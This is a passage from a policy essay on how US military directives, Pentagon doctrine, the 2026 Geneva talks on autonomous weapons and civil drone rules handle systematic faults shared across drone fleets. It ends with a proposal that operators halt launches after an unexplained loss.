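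The directive is more specific about design. It requires displays that operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, it must stop or ask for further input. This limit matters for shared faults, as Scharre's comparison of the HARM missile and the Harpy drone showed. But it applies to each weapon separately, so 50 drones with the same flaw could all stay within their permitted time and area and still attack 50 wrong targets.

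The review and testing requirements come closest to addressing errors shared across a fleet. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and testers must recheck the software after changes. Retesting can show whether an update has broken functions that used to work, but it is much less likely to reveal an error that appears only in conditions nobody thought to test, as happened when F-22s crossed the International Date Line.

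US policy may be moving from management by consent, in which a person approves actions, to management by exception. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a new chapter that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, a human initiates actions at present. However, "actions" could include things much less serious than a strike, such as pointing a sensor.

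The doctrine also suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but it warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. According to the Russian news site Mail.ru, it also tells the military not to rely too much on AI output without human control. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts could be accurate, since the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future.

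Directive 3000.09 may also change. A presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that early September deadline. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions while keeping their basic structure. The Pentagon is also organising to use more of these weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

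### The Geneva talks

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. States have been discussing in Geneva for more than a decade whether to add specific rules for autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

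The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that most others support. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) named Russia, the United States, India and Israel as mainly responsible for preventing treaty negotiations at the 2021 review conference. States at that conference agreed only to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" over ten days of meetings in 2022.

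In the 2026 talks, a group of government experts reached consensus on elements for a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A May 2025 draft by the group's chair gives an idea of the options the experts had been discussing. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", limits on the types of targets and on the duration, area and scale of operations, and measures to reduce automation bias.

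Of these measures, a limit on scale would most reduce the harm from shared faults. If a commander may release only five drones, each with one warhead, before someone reviews the results, a flaw in their target recognition can cause at most five wrong strikes before that review. Measures against automation bias could range from a training slide to an independent source of evidence, which would be far more effective. The Patriot crews in 2003 could only recheck the kind of data that had led to the system's errors, so warning them about bias would not have helped much.

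States then had to decide in November whether to negotiate a treaty. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement. The month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked for a one-year mandate and argued that states should act before these weapons become entrenched in military practice.

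Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS that the US and Russia opposed binding rules. Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient. The US has preferred non-binding measures, including the code of conduct it proposed in 2021, and has argued that autonomy could make some attacks more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. A practical objection to a treaty is that a software update can remove a step that requires human approval, and other states may not be able to detect the change, even from a drone's wreckage.

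Treaty supporters can reply that most laws of war are hard to verify and still affect what armies buy and how they train. A binding rule would also give a soldier or an engineer grounds to refuse. I find this fairly convincing for weapons that target people, where a mistake is worst, and less so for defences against missiles.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, similarly wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control.

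A ban on targeting people would limit the worst results of a shared fault, because no software could carry images or rules for finding human targets. It wouldn't have helped with the white pickups in the Swarm Forge trial, which the drones apparently took for military vehicles. The ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons could cover such cases, depending on how "unpredictable" is defined. A systematic error is repeatable, so engineers can predict it once they know the cause, but until then the weapon may pass every test. A useful definition would have to consider how many realistic conditions the testers covered, as well as how consistently the weapon behaved in them.

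The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise: states agreed to "develop" an instrument over two years, after some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will also make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the compromise a significant achievement, though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

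An agreement to develop an instrument is more than the 2021 conference achieved, but it doesn't restrict anything yet, and a single state can still block consensus in 2028. Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as other states did for landmines and cluster munitions, which would probably be quicker. But the US and Russia, which are among the states whose drones matter most here, never joined the landmine treaty.

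### Rules for a fault that other aircraft share

The table shows what the rules would require before the next flight or strike if a drone crashed without explanation or a strike hit the wrong vehicle. It also shows whether anyone would have to look for a pattern.

| Rule | Before the next flight or strike | Looking for a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Part 107 | Pilot must not fly a drone they have reason to think is unsafe | No specific duty |
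| Delivery exemptions | Depends on each company's conditions | Depends on each company's conditions |
| Proposed Part 108 | Coordinator intervenes if necessary for safety | Safety management system for certificate holders, safety data from manufacturers |
| EU drone rules | Depends on the procedures in the authorisation | Duty to analyse groups of occurrences |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Supervisor must be able to stop the system, where the article applies | Supervisor must be able to notice anomalies |
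| Directive 3000.09 | Weapon must stop or ask if it cannot attack as intended | Review before use, retesting after changes |
| Geneva talks | No new rule yet | No new rule yet |

Almost everything in the left-hand column concerns one aircraft or one attack. Where the rules require a search for patterns, it mostly relies on records and analysis that take days or longer.

Crewed aviation has a stronger rule for shared faults. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft that is likely to exist in others of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive that binds every operator of the type.

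Human oversight doesn't guarantee that a fleet with a systematic error will be grounded quickly. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 after flight-control software pushed its nose down. Nine days later, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but let the type keep flying. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 after the same software pushed its nose down, and the FAA grounded the type three days later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

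Under Part 108, manufacturers would show that their drones meet industry standards that the FAA accepts, instead of obtaining traditional airworthiness certificates. This suits drones, which manufacturers redesign often, but it makes the manufacturers' own safety data more important for finding a shared fault. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash. Even if it could ground a drone model that quickly, the example fleet would make about 3,240 flights in that time.

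The company therefore has to order the first halt. The FAA could require this without waiting for Part 108 by adding a condition to each approval that lets one operator fly several drones. After an unexplained loss, the company would have to hold further launches with the same software in similar conditions until someone had found the aircraft and ruled out an obvious shared cause. A military rule would be harder to write because a unit under attack may not be able to stop firing. But it could at least require a commander planning an attack to review the first strike before releasing more drones with the same target-recognition software.
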